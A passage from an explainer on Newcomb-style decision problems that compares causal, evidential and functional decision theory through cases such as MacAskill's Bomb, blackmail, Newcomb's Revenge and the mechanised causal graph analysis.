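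Another reply uses the idea that an act is rational only if it still looks best to someone certain she will do it. None of the buyer's three options passes this test. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz assumes that the agent should then remain undecided, in a stable state where no option looks better than staying undecided. He also finds problems with no such state and is unsure what to say about them. The seller's offer has such a state, in which the buyer is evenly divided between the two boxes. But she will eventually buy one, and if the seller can tell which, she still loses 25 cents on average.

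Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, considers a similar problem by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, in which CDT seems to recommend a gamble over a safe option. Solomon shows that CDT recommends the gamble only if the agent is indifferent to risk. A causal theorist can therefore either be risk-averse and choose the safe option, or argue that risk aversion is irrational and so is preferring the safe option. Risk aversion would also let a cautious buyer refuse the boxes at the original stakes. But a seller who is right 99 percent of the time could put $90 in a $1 box and still make a profit. According to CDT, the buyer would then have at least an even chance of getting $90 for $1, which only an extremely cautious person would turn down.

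In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow presents another sequence of choices in which CDT appears to lead to long-run poverty. Gallow blames this on a mistaken idea of when one decision is part of a larger one, and argues that causal theorists who correct it will no longer violate the usual principles of consistent choice.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a more drastic change. The buyer could use several probability distributions, including one in which the first box is probably empty and one in which the second is, and judge each purchase by the distribution that makes it look worst. She would then buy nothing, but she would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is worth $1,000 more under every distribution. This seems the best reply for someone who wants to keep the event view, but it gives up the standard assumption that a rational agent assigns one probability to each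 possibility.

### The bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, is a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A Predictor who died long ago simulated you to find out which you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and nothing there if she predicted Left. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. In a note, she tells you that she predicted Right and so put a bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation or any later prediction.

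Under both CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100. According to MacAskill, under FDT you should take Left, because if your algorithm's output were "Left", the simulation's would have been "Left" too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb. He thinks this choice violates a principle that any decision theory should respect. The principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, is that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the best one.

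The case for taking Left depends on judging the policy as a whole. Suppose burning to death is as bad for an agent as losing D dollars. If she is disposed to take Left even after reading the note, she meets a bomb only when the Predictor errs, so her policy costs D divided by a trillion trillion on average. If she is disposed to take Right, she pays $100. Taking Left is the better policy unless D is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

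Demski compares the objection to the complaint of a gambler who takes excellent odds, loses, and then calls the bet foolish. MacAskill had argued that judging choices by earlier probabilities would make someone order an avocado sandwich because she used to expect to prefer avocado, even after finding that she prefers hummus. Demski answers that the best policy in that case is to order whichever sandwich she turns out to like. Acting on what she learns conflicts with her earlier view only in cases like Bomb, where a prediction of how she would respond to one observation affects what she observes.

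The comparison with the gambler is not exact, because a gambler who has lost can't take the bet back, while you can still take Right. Another reply to MacAskill offers a closer parallel. A Predictor bets two of its dollars against one of yours on a fair coin. You can refuse to pay if you lose, but when you win, the Predictor pays only if it predicted that you would have paid after losing. If you always pay your losses, you gain 50 cents a round on average. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs keeps her dollar whenever she loses, so the Predictor never pays her when she wins.

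The post that proposed pragmatic FDT compares Bomb to a ransomware attack. A criminal encrypts a company's files only if he expects the company to pay, so criminals almost never attack a company known to refuse. If one wrongly expects such a company to pay, it loses its files, and the post treats that loss as an acceptable result of a good policy. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes following such advice as cooperating with one's past self, which some people may find easier to accept.

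Participants in the discussion of MacAskill's essay also asked what the simulation saw. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, the Predictor learned only whether she would take Left when it was empty. Your response to a visible bomb then doesn't affect the forecast, and updateless decision theory (UDT) agrees that you should take Right. If the simulated agent saw a bomb too, you might be the simulation. A selfish agent would reason that her choice doesn't matter if she is the simulation and that Left will kill her if she is real, so she should take Right. UDT can't support this reasoning because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". One participant therefore conceded that Bomb works against UDT as a theory for selfish humans, but not for artificial agents, which needn't be selfish. Another pointed out that even a selfish person would want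 to commit to Left before opening her eyes, and someone replied that she had made no such commitment.

### Is the payoff really guaranteed?

Soares denies that he gives up guaranteed payoffs. He imagines someone telling you that you can have a cookie or a bonk on the head, and that you will choose the bonk. If you take the cookie, you make that description false, so you can't use it to work out what you would get. He thinks the same is true of the traveller whom a driver rescued from the desert because he expected her to pay. If the driver can't be wrong, there is no possible case in which she is in town and doesn't pay. Soares says that when she imagines not paying, she should imagine dying in the desert.

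He accepts that one can object to imagining her somewhere other than where she already is. He replies that the objection is to his view of what is possible, and that by his own count he always takes the larger payoff.

The Predictor in Bomb can be wrong. Soares handles imperfect predictors by working out what to do if the prediction is right and what to do if it is wrong, then combining the results. He argues that the rival theories agree about how to combine them, so any disagreement must come from the case where the prediction is right. But the answer also depends on how probable each case is. Before you read the note, the chance of an error is one in a trillion trillion. If you have seen the bomb and take Left, the Predictor has certainly made an error. Soares's method favours Left only if you keep using the earlier probability, and MacAskill disputes that you should.

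### Revenge on one-boxers

Schwarz's examples put the known loss in more familiar settings. In one, someone has committed an indiscretion and can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim will never be in this position again. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because blackmailers mostly avoid people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks the victim would be insane to refuse, since he is already being blackmailed and no choice of his can undo that.

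Schwarz admits that he can't prove this from premises both sides accept. But he disputes the claim that followers of FDT do better than followers of CDT, because who does better depends on what one counts. Among people who have received the blackmailer's demand, those who pay do far better. Over a lifetime, people known to refuse may do better because they receive fewer demands. Schwarz would rather get the same protection by changing what people want. A follower of CDT with a strong sense of pride would also refuse to pay, and twins who cared about each other would stay silent.

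Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, presents a variant called Newcomb's Revenge that penalizes one-boxers. The agent again faces an open box with $1,000 and a closed box. A demon has worked out what she would do in the original Newcomb's problem, and has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she would take both boxes there. Everyone takes both boxes in the new game, so people disposed to take one box in the original get $1,000, and people disposed to take two get $1,001,000.

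With a reliable Predictor, a one-boxing disposition gains about $999,000 in the original game and loses $1,000,000 in Newcomb's Revenge. So the better disposition depends on which game a person is more likely to face. A commenter argued that people face something like the original game all the time, whenever others decide how far to trust them, and that vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz doubted that everyday cases match the original game, because real people also care about integrity, fairness and reputation.

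Schwarz regards the two games as equally fair. A defender of FDT can reply that the payoff in the original game depends on what the agent would do in that game, while the payoff in Newcomb's Revenge depends on what she would do in a different game. The difference is real, but it doesn't help someone whose only argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer.

Schwarz's example of the man whose father followed FDT serves the same purpose, since a CDT follower in his position would stay childless and happy. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* answers that the two men don't face the same odds, since only the first man's existence depends on what FDT recommends. If the father had followed CDT, the CDT follower would almost certainly never have been born.

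### Separating the verdicts

FDT differs from CDT in several ways at once, so it is not obvious which difference a case like Bomb puts to the test. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate them by adding nodes to the usual graphs. Each ordinary variable gets a second node, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule, or policy. With the less important mechanisms left out, Newcomb's problem looks like this:

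Decision rule → Decision → Money

Decision rule → Prediction → Money

CDT and EDT both evaluate the decision itself, given whatever the agent has observed. FDT intervenes on the decision rule and ignores her observations. It also uses a graph that includes logical as well as physical dependence, so changing her rule changes every copy of it.

MacDermott and colleagues apply six theories to three problems. Under "updateless" theories, the agent chooses a rule and ignores observations, while under "updateful" ones she chooses a decision and takes observations into account. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes, and the Predictor has put the million in one of them only if it predicted that she would take just that box on seeing it full.

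| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the ordinary problem, choosing a rule is enough to make a causal theorist take one box. Her rule physically affects the forecast, and she has seen nothing bearing on the forecast that she would have to ignore.

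With transparent boxes, she must also ignore what she sees. If she takes the million's presence as given, her choice of rule can't change the forecast, and taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more. If the Predictor is right 99 percent of the time, people who reason this way average $11,000, while people committed to leaving the $1,000 whenever they see the million average $990,010.

The twin case is the only one that requires more than choosing a rule and ignoring observations. Under the physical reading, intervening on one twin's rule changes how one machine runs the program but doesn't affect the other machine, so updateless CDT defects. Under the logical reading, the intervention changes what the program does wherever it runs, so FDT cooperates.

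Bomb, like Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, tests whether an agent should ignore her observations when deciding. An updateless causal theorist would take Left for the same reason as a follower of FDT, without appealing to logical dependence. A follower of updateful FDT would cooperate with her twin and take Right. Bomb is therefore evidence against ignoring observations, and a person can treat her decision as the output of a computation without accepting that she should take Left, the verdict MacAskill objects to.

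The same graphs show that the agent's choice depends on when its rule comes into force. Oesterheld and Conitzer considered a form of CDT that follows whatever policy the agent would have committed to before the first choice in a problem. It avoids the 20-cent fee on Monday, but it still buys a box in the single offer, because the seller makes her prediction before that first choice. Updateless CDT refuses the box, because in the graph the buyer's rule comes before the prediction.

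What the first kind of theory recommends can also depend on trivial details. Suppose that on Thursday someone decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday the Predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's boxes. She should take one box because her first choice came before the scan. If she had never faced the peppermint decision, she should take two.

MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It gives the same answer in all three problems, and the agent needs to know only how agents' rules correlate with what happens to those agents, without discovering any logical dependence. They expect it to differ from FDT mainly in cases like the smoker's gene, which some philosophers consider poorly defined. If they are right, the twins are a reason for an agent to consider more than physical causes, but not necessarily a reason to suppose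 that a fixed computation has a different output.

### How philosophers answer

The latest PhilPapers figures are still those from 2020, when 39 percent of respondents favoured two boxes and 31 percent favoured one. In the 2009 survey, 31 percent favoured two boxes, 21 percent favoured one, and 47 percent gave another answer. Among those who chose a side, the share favouring two boxes fell from about 60 percent to about 56 percent.
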